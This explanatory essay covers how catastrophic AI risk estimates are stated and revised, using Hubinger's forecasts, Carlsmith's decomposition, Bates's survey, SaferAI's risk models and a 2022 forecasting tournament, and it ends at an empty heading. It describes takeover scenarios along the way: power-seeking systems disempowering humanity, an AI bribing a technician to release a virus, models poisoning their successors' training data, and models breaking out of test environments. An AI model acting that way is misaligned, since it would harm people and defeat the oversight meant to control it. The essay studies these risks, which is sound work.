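# Stating and revising confidence in assessments of catastrophic AI scenarios

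## What does it mean to be confident about a catastrophe that has never happened?

Assessments of catastrophic AI risk are judgements about very large-scale harm that artificial intelligence might cause but has not yet caused. AI developers, outside evaluators, academics and forecasters all publish them. With no past cases to count, these groups describe a scenario, a chain of events that leads from AI systems to a specified harm, and judge how likely it is. Not all of them say how far a reader should trust that judgement.

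Two statements that came out of the AI company Anthropic in August and September 2026 show how much the details matter. In August the company published a Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers of its own models, which raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes situations" from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A model is misaligned, roughly, when it works towards something that a well-informed person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles its makers set for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models, dated 1 September, repeated the rating. About a week later Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*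 (2026) quoted his estimate of ">10% within the next decade".

Hubinger held both views at once, and they are compatible because they cover different systems. "The risk from present models is low", he wrote in a passage that the British radio station Gaydio quoted. He worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems start building smarter versions of themselves. Anthropic's rating excludes such systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim review of the document, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that it covers only misalignment risk from present models, as of 15 July 2026. Hubinger's figure covers whatever anyone builds until about 2036.

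The two statements also measure different things. Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned computation after accounting for safeguards, which depends on both the probability and the size of the harm. Hubinger gave the probability of a single outcome.

Hubinger's 10% and Anthropic's rating could conflict in one way. Anthropic's rating includes the risk that today's models might corrupt their successors, for instance by poisoning their training data. If Hubinger thought most of his 10% came from this risk, starting with the models of July 2026, he could hardly call the risk from those models low. Nothing in his post suggests he thinks so, and the two statements therefore appear consistent, though both could still be wrong.

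### The parts of a complete risk statement

The comparison only works because one can recover, for each statement, what it is about. Six items turn out to matter.

| | Anthropic's rating | Hubinger's post |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models | Death of all humans |
| Time window | Follows from the models covered | The next decade |
| Systems | Anthropic's present models | Any AI, including systems nobody has built |
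| Conditions | Present safeguards in operation | None stated |
| Likelihood | "Low" | Above 10% |
| Confidence | Lower than before | None stated |

Most confusion starts with the outcome being estimated. In this field a catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, though sources differ on how large. The narrower term "existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, a person can consistently give 10% to extinction and 25% to existential catastrophe. The popular shorthand "p(doom)" hides this difference. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, warned in Hubinger's thread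 of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is a wider category than extinction alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which could mean almost any of these outcomes.

The essay *Varieties of Doom* also argues that merging the outcomes merges the threat models, the accounts of how the harm would come about. Extinction by an engineered virus and a slow loss of political control have different causes and remedies, and it is hard to argue that a single figure for both is too high or too low. Hubinger did well on this point. The newsletter Interconnects, which is critical of the whole debate about extinction, credits him with at least being clear. Interconnects considers complete extinction so unlikely that it "isn't worth discussing", but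 considers AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, worth debating. Readers could not have told those two judgements apart if both had been expressed as views about "doom".

The time window changes the size of a risk estimate more than people expect. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year if the rate is constant. But Hubinger thinks the risk is low now and will rise if AI begins to improve itself, so dividing his figure by ten doesn't give a good estimate of the risk for next year.

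Conditions are the part of a forecast that reporters most easily add or drop. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently. This is a conditional judgement, which doesn't include how likely developers are to do that. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives within the decade, gives a 50% chance that it does, and ignores every other route to extinction. Their overall figure is then 0.5 × 20%, or 10%. Two people who publicly quote 20% and 10% may therefore hold the same views, with one giving the conditional figure and the other the overall one.

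Hubinger's post gave a probability "greater than" 10% and attached no condition. The summary at the top of *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the "greater than" and added a condition, giving a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". Readers of the summary would take 10% as a point estimate for a world without those safeguards, but Hubinger gave it as a lower bound for the world as he expects it to go. Someone who privately believes the probability is 40% could have written the same post.

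### Chance and ignorance

A probability in statements like these is a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence: how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows, on a scale from 0 to 1. The textbook way to measure a credence is to ask for a fair price. Someone with a credence of 10% should think £10 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event occurs. (The test breaks down for human extinction, because nobody would be there to collect.)

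Degrees of belief can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Before a die is thrown, the result depends on chance. After it has landed under a cup, the result is settled, but a person who has not looked still gives each face a probability of one in six. This second kind, which comes from lack of knowledge, is called epistemic uncertainty, and lifting the cup removes it.

A 10% risk of disaster can reflect either chance or uncertainty about a fact, with very different consequences. Suppose that every new generation of AI systems carries its own independent 10% chance of disaster. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the standard method of building these systems is fatally flawed, in which case the first generation is certain to bring disaster, and a 90% chance that the method is sound and no generation ever will. The risk from the first generation is 10% in both cases. Over ten generations,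 the chance of disaster rises to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) in the first case but stays at 10% in the second. In the second case, a good enough experiment could show whether the method is flawed and move the credence close to 0 or 1, whereas in the first, no experiment could predict which generation would bring disaster.

Real assessments mix chance and ignorance, though the disputes are mostly about ignorance. Nobody knows yet whether present training methods would give a superintelligent system aims that people would regret, but the answer is a fact about those methods. Whether a tired engineer notices an alarm is closer to chance. Hubinger admitted missing knowledge when he said that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which gives some reason to think his estimate could change a lot.

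### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, while confidence is how well supported that judgement is, and therefore how little modest new evidence should shift it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave both in August 2026. He put the risk at 10% to 20%, Scribner reports, and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". These statements are consistent, since a middling likelihood can be held with very low confidence. Axios observed that people inside an AI lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas the public hears a safety alarm, as it would if an aircraft maker gave those odds for its next plane.

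In a hypothetical example, two analysts want to know what share of new AI models will break out of their test environment during security testing. Both give the next model a 10% chance of doing so. Neither knows the true share, so each spreads probability across all possible values, from 0 to 100%.

The Beta distribution is a standard curve for this purpose. Its two parameters act like counts of the models that broke out and the models that did not, and its average is the first count divided by the sum of both. Analyst A holds Beta(1,9), which is roughly the experience of ten models with one breakout. Analyst B holds Beta(10,90), which is like a hundred models with ten breakouts. Both curves average 10%, but A's is much wider. The middle 90% of A's belief runs from about 0.6% to 28%, while B's runs from about 6% to 15%. To learn from a new case, each analyst adds one to the matching count.

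| Further evidence | Analyst A, from Beta(1,9) | Analyst B, from Beta(10,90) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/10 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |
| One model breaks out | 2/11 = 18.2% | 11/101 = 10.9% |
| One model does not | 1/11 = 9.1% | 10/101 = 9.9% |
| Ten in a row do not | 1/20 = 5.0% | 10/110 = 9.1% |

One breakout nearly doubles A's estimate but barely changes B's. This difference doesn't affect a bet on the next model alone, since A and B would pay the same price. It matters when a decision depends on several cases, or when there is time to learn more before deciding. For example, A puts the chance that the next two models will *both* break out at 1.8%, and B puts it at 1.1%, because A gives more weight to the possibility that breakouts are common.

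### Weight and resilience

John Maynard Keynes illustrated this distinction with two urns in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The person drawing a ball knows that the first urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, but knows only that each ball in the second is either black or white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but far more evidence supports that figure for the first. Keynes called the amount of evidence the weight of the argument. He held that new evidence always adds weight, though it may raise or lower the probability.

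In the late 1970s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a way to calculate weight by measuring a credence's resilience, which is 1 minus the largest shift that any item in a given set of possible evidence would produce in the credence. Suppose the two analysts' credences are about the model after next, and the possible evidence is the result for the next model. A's 10% can move by at most 8.2 percentage points, so its resilience is 0.918. B's can move by at most 0.9 points, so its resilience is 0.991. The philosopher James Joyce argued in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) that weight typically shows up in how stable a credence is under new information, not in its value.

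Resilience, or how little a credence would move given new evidence, is a better measure of confidence for one-off events than the tally. Human extinction has no "share of cases" to estimate, and it is unclear what a curve over its true probability would describe. An analyst can still estimate how far a 10% credence would move if, say, researchers found a hidden harmful aim in a widely used model, or learned to rule such aims out. An analyst who cannot do this has not really said how confident they are in the 10% estimate.

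Keynes's claim that evidence always adds weight is less secure. The economist Jochen Runde pointed out in 1990 that one can also understand weight as a balance between what a person knows and what that person knows to be missing. In that sense, a discovery can lower weight by revealing how much there was to find out. Analyst A's case partly fits this description. After one breakout, A's tally grows from ten to eleven, but the standard deviation of A's curve, the usual measure of spread, also grows, from 9.0 to 11.1 points.

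Anthropic's revision fits the same pattern. The company said it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. According to Mowshowitz, the detailed claims in Anthropic's argument support "very low", and the company chose "low" as a precaution. That choice is defensible, but the rating now reflects both the likelihood and the doubt about it, so a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell a well-supported "low" from an uncertain "very low".

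### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Weather forecasters earn trust through calibration. When a good forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked this way, because extinction can happen at most once and anyone checking the forecasts will be living in a world where it has not happened.

Survival is evidence that the risk of extinction is low, but very weak evidence. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 10% chance of extinction within the decade while the other gives 0.1%. Their forecasts imply a 90% and a 99.9% chance of survival. If humanity survives the decade, then by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the reader's trust in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 47.4%, even though the two estimates of extinction risk differ by a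 factor of a hundred.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a number from a head of alignment science sounds like an expert estimate even though nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no established field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right about the lack of precedent and track record, but this is a reason to avoid high confidence in any figure, including a tiny one, because the view that extinction is too improbable to discuss has no track record either.

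Disasters that leave survivors can recur, so a record of them could build up. Forecasters can also be scored on nearer and smaller events, though their skill at those may not carry over to catastrophes. For extinction itself, readers can examine only the reasoning behind the number. Hubinger named the outcome and the decade in his post, but as GDN Online noted, he did not explain how AI systems would come to wipe people out, so someone who doubts his 10% estimate has no particular step to dispute.

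## How is a scenario turned into a probability?

Hubinger's post gave a number without the steps behind it. Analysts who want readers to be able to check their reasoning often split a scenario into steps, judge how likely each one is, and combine the results, a method called decomposition. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity would permanently lose control of its future to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended.

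### Carlsmith's six premises

The scenario starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A system that plans well and has a goal its makers would reject therefore has a reason to gain power over people and keep it. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would allow them to do. He calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

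| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
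| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last figure is the probability that all six premises hold, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He gives reasons for each premise, so a reader can reject one figure and keep the rest. He puts the second at 80% because he expects planning and an understanding of power to be useful for many tasks, and leaves 20% for a future in which collections of narrow, specialised systems do those tasks instead. On the third, he worries that developers select systems for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding the aims behind it. He goes no higher than 40% because testing should expose many problems and companies have strong reasons not to release a dangerous product. On the fifth, he doubts that a trillion-dollar failure must lead to the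 end of human control. Damage on that scale is about six times that of Hurricane Katrina but still far short of that outcome, and people might respond in time.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to above 10%, without giving reasons or new figures for the premises. Four of the six premises could not bring the product to 10% on their own, even if set to 100%. The third or the fifth could, but either would have to rise from 40% to about 78%. He may instead have raised several premises a little, or given more weight to scenarios that the six premises leave out. Readers cannot tell which, so they have less to dispute in the revised figure than in the original.

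### Where multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith adjusts for this in the fourth premise. He thinks serious failures become a lot more likely if people have strong incentives to build these systems and safe ones are much harder to build. But he warns that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the steps as more independent than they are.

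A hypothetical chain of five steps shows how much it can matter to condition each step on the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are hard to control, in which case each step has a 90% chance of happening. If they are easy to control, each step has a 30% chance. Each step taken alone then has a 60% chance, and multiplying the five together gives 7.8%. The correct probability that all five happen is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is 29.6%. Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so an analyst who conditioned properly would give the five steps probabilities of roughly 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

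A long chain can also push the result down. An analyst who never gives any step more than 90% cannot get above about 35% with ten steps, or about 12% with twenty, however strong the evidence. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this sort of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Listing enough stages and giving each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely.

Carlsmith replies that people who use a short argument or judge the conclusion directly may forget how many things have to happen first, and some outcomes do depend on many things. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The exact product is 4.6%, and the shorter version should give at least 5.1%, because any future that fits the six premises also fits the three, but a gap that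 small hardly matters. The check is fairly weak, though, because he was already used to thinking in six premises, as he admits.

The objection is therefore a good reason to test long chains, but not to reject them all. One warning sign is a series of middling probabilities that stay about the same from step to step.

Decomposition can also miss routes to the same harm. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Less sophisticated systems might seek power too. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, so his 5% is a lower bound even for the type of catastrophe he studies. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power for themselves. Small omissions add up. Five independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total risk of 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵).

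Multiplying out the steps of a scenario can make it seem too unlikely, but telling it as a vivid story can make it seem too likely. A story in which an AI system rents a server, bribes a laboratory technician and releases an engineered virus that causes a pandemic may sound more believable than the bare claim that AI will cause a pandemic. It cannot be more probable, because every future that fits the story also fits the bare claim. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith has similar doubts about his own scenario, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

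### Replacing single figures with ranges

Carlsmith's total ranges from about 1% with low-end probabilities for the premises to about 40% with high-end ones. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

One response is to use a range for every step and carry the ranges through the calculation. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, tried this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a philanthropic fund's 2022 essay contest. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked them to assume that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and to estimate the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an AGI that escapes human control.

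Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. One low answer makes the whole product low, because the other five can't be above 100% and so can't raise it. Bates concluded from this that we probably live in a low-risk world, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

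The 1.6% figure is a geometric mean of the odds, which is an unusual choice of average. It multiplies the odds from all the simulations and takes a root, so very low results have a lot of influence. The plain average of the same simulations is about 9.6%, and it is the right average for someone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is. For example, if the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the fair price for a ticket that pays £100 in a disaster is about £15. This matches the plain average of 15%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives only 2%. Some people defend geometric averages for the different task of pooling several people's forecasts.

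If the steps are independent, adding ranges doesn't lower the expected risk, because the mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means. The 18.7% was higher than the 9.6% because Bates had used the geometric mean of the odds for each step there too, and most of the answers to those questions were high.

Drawing each answer separately also combines answers from different people. If one respondent gives every step 20% and another gives every step 90%, their overall estimates are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the average to 2.8%, because many of the simulated respondents are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others. When Bates kept each real respondent's answers together, the plain average rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric figure from 1.6% to 2.3%. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme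 answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it to about 7%.

Critics also objected that the result depends on a purely conjunctive model, in which catastrophe requires every step to happen. Bates concedes that the conclusion holds only if AI risk works like a series of weighted coin tosses that must all come up heads. One could just as well describe *safety* as a chain, in which developers must solve the technical problem, competitors must all use the solution, governments must catch those who don't, and so on. If six such steps had the same spread of answers as Bates's survey, about half the simulated worlds would have less than a 3% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the structure of the model would have reversed the conclusion. Bates tried merging some steps and found much the same pattern, but the shorter model was still conjunctive.

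The simulations do show that a moderate average can hide very different possible worlds. The 5% of results that give a probability of 50% or higher account for at least a quarter of the 9.6% average. Bates reasonably concludes that finding out whether we live in a high-risk world may be more useful than refining the average.

### Building a risk model from data

Bates's inputs were opinions about very broad claims. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to bring the steps closer to things people can measure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. They argue that analysts need both, because those who lack scenarios tend to estimate whatever they have data for, and scenarios can't be weighed against each other without estimates.

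Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's six-step procedure, using cyberattacks as the test case. They first choose which scenarios to model. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities, and the team kept those that were plausible, based on past incidents or expert judgement, and in which AI seemed likely to help. Amateur hackers, for instance, rarely attack well-guarded defence targets, which makes that combination less plausible.

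Murray and colleagues next split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. How finely to split is a matter of judgement. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI systems. But specifying one path can exclude others that an expert would have included in a broader estimate. Experts may also imagine different paths for different steps, so that the combined figures don't describe a coherent attack. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when an expert can estimate the step, and they leave out events that an attack could succeed without.

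The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents and expert review. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasoning for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of past cases.

The team then needs evidence about what AI adds. They mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because these are cheap to run and allow comparisons between AI systems. They ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system would be to succeed at a given stage if a particular task were the hardest the system could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The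 experts first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. SaferAI has also used language models as simulated experts.

As a made-up example, suppose an attack has four stages, and AI makes three of them easier and lets each group attack twice as often.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that all four stages succeed | 50% × 40% × 80% × 25% = 4% | 60% × 50% × 80% × 40% = 9.6% |
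| Successful attacks each year | 40 | 192 |
| Annual damage at $2 million per attack | $80 million | $384 million |

None of these changes is dramatic, but together they raise the damage almost fivefold. Real inputs are ranges, so the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. From the resulting spread of damages, the team can estimate, for example, the chance that annual losses exceed $1 billion. A regulator can compare that chance with a limit set in advance.

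In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that most current models assume the inputs are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". The number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. An AI system that gets better at writing code could make several stages of an attack easier at once, and drawing each input independently would then understate how often the attacker succeeds at every stage.

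A Bayesian network can represent some of this. It is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead into it. SaferAI's companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses one for its attack scenarios. But a Bayesian network requires more estimates. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, can require 1,024 separate probabilities. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to one another.

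Murray and colleagues also intend the method to cover loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. That will be much harder. Cybercrime is common enough that analysts can start from the damage it does without AI, but loss of control to AI has no such baseline. The benchmarks are another weakness. Jackson and colleagues regard them as better evidence that an AI system has an ability than of how likely anyone is to use that ability to cause harm. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the simulation would still process expert opinion consistently, but a precise-looking output would not make that opinion any better supported.

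### Separating the writers from the pricers

A risk model can only cover scenarios that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on history see only the first group. The paper proposes imagining as many events from the third group as possible, then estimating their probability and cost.

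One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters, who price risks professionally, would estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then receive a summary, and the teams would repeat the process using what they had learned. Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model of this process to argue that the two teams should stay independent.

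There are also good psychological reasons for this. Someone who has spent weeks making a story believable will struggle to judge how likely it is. Having to defend a probability may also lead a writer to drop the strangest ideas, which are the ones others are most likely to have missed.

American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024 a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in a light south-westerly wind. Insurers need this much detail to work out which buildings the radioactive cloud would reach. But the same detail makes the exact event extremely unlikely, so anyone who wants a probability has to estimate it for the whole class of attacks that the scenario represents. The choice of which attacks to include in that class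 can change the estimate as much as any evidence.

The Atlanta exercise also covered only the losses from the attack, not its probability. It is therefore a precedent for only half of the underwriters' job, probably the easier half. Underwriters would have no past claims to use in pricing a loss of control to AI. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove this deep uncertainty. More modestly, it requires someone other than the author to quantify each scenario, which could restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency.

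### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these methods produce a probability on the assumption that the method is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why that assumption matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

**P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)**

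The vertical bar means "given". A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the risk if its reasoning holds. The second half of the formula covers disasters that happen when the reasoning is faulty, whether or not the flaw caused them.

Suppose engineers calculate that a new machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. A reader finds their argument convincing but allows a 0.1% chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the reader thinks the chance of disaster is still only 0.1%.

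| Part of the formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 0.000000001 × 0.999 | about 1 in a billion |
| The argument is flawed | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1 in a million |
| Total | | just over 1 in a million |

The total is about a thousand times the engineers' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total.

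A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before one American collider opened, physicists considered whether it might create a hypothetical form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

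The safety case was flawed because it relied partly on Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would see this record even in a universe where such disasters were common. Experts missed the flaw, and the collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake was harmless.

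Some risk figures are so small that they can hardly be anyone's real degree of belief, because the argument behind them might be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one-in-10,000 chance that the argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was, the probability of disaster from that possibility alone would be 10⁻¹³, which is 10²⁷ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

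Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in an argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but a one-in-a-billion estimate can rise much further than it can fall. Correcting a moderate estimate for possible flaws can move it either way. Suppose a reader gives the argument behind Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate an 80% chance of being a sound guide. If the reader would otherwise put the risk at 1%, the total falls to 4.3%; if they would otherwise put it at 30%, the total rises to 10.1%.

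The formula therefore gives no general reason to raise estimates of AI risk. It counts most against confident claims that the risk is almost zero, including the lowest results in Bates's simulations. Some of those were around one in a million, and the chance that a six-step model misdescribes the future of AI is much greater than that.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability someone would give X if the best available argument failed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it in the collider case. They recommend adding independent arguments to make the term less important. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva offered three. It first argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and charged black holes from natural collisions would already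 have proved harmless. If that argument failed too, the long survival of very dense stars would show that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. The study is wrong about the danger only if all three arguments fail.

AI risk analysts could combine methods in the same way, for example by comparing a chain of premises with a risk model and with direct forecasts. This helps only to the extent that the methods would fail for different reasons. If the experts who estimate the steps of a risk model based their views on the same reports as the forecasters, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

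## What do experts and forecasters estimate, and how good is their record?

Direct forecasts give the probability of catastrophe without estimating the intermediate steps. Those that reach the news vary widely and mostly come from researchers who volunteered them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two alongside Hubinger's 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A list of people who chose to speak can't show how common their views are. Surveys and forecasting tournaments ask a defined group the same question, which shows the spread of opinion within it, and some of the answers can eventually be checked against events.

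### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology, and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most superforecasters earned the title by predicting geopolitical events, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts in stages and could win prizes for well-argued explanations.

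The tournament asked about AI causing a catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, or extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported each group's median, the value with half the answers above it and half below.

| Outcome caused by AI | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
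| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' median comes from only 29 people, so a slightly different group could have changed it considerably.

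The definition of extinction also lowered the estimates. Several teams doubted that an AI system would bother to kill people in remote places, and one pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. That is a sensible reason to give extinction a low probability, but it doesn't affect the probability that humanity loses control of its future. If AI systems permanently ruled eight billion living people, that would count as neither outcome in the table, but it would count towards Carlsmith's 5%. Part of the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters' 0.38% therefore exists because they answered different questions.

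### Why the two groups did not converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of argument, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The institute had hoped the process would bring the groups closer together.

The format may explain some of this. Participants had 59 questions, and some complained afterwards that the debate never settled on the few that mattered most. The groups also came from different circles. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, so the experts' higher figures partly reflect who enters the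 field. Those figures could still be right, since people may also enter the field because they have looked closely at the problem.

The teams' written explanations contain two main disputes. The first was over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Sceptics pointed to a long history of failed predictions about AI, while others pointed to recent progress that had exceeded forecasts. The second was over whether AI systems, if they did become that advanced, would have the means and a reason to kill people, and whether people would notice and stop them.

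If the first dispute were the main one, most of the disagreement should disappear once everyone assumes that advanced AI arrives. The institute tried something close to this in a survey after the tournament, asking participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. It defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
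|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI as the cause, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

(The first row covers only people who answered the later survey, which is why it differs from the tournament's main results.)

The ratio between the two groups' estimates narrows only a little when both assume that AGI will be built, so they must also disagree about what AGI would do. The ratio narrows much more when the forecast allows another century. Some superforecasters apparently doubted that the danger would come quickly more than they doubted that it existed.

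The rise from the first row to the second is hard to interpret because the follow-up question asked for the probability of "human extinction" without saying that AI had to be the cause. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in the main tournament, the superforecasters had already put extinction from *any* cause by 2100 at 1%, and the experts as a whole had put it at 6%. The two groups later gave the same figures when told to assume AGI, so anyone who took the follow-up question literally may not have raised their estimate at all. Comparing the groups within each row is safer, because everyone in a row answered the same question.

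### What a broader panel estimates

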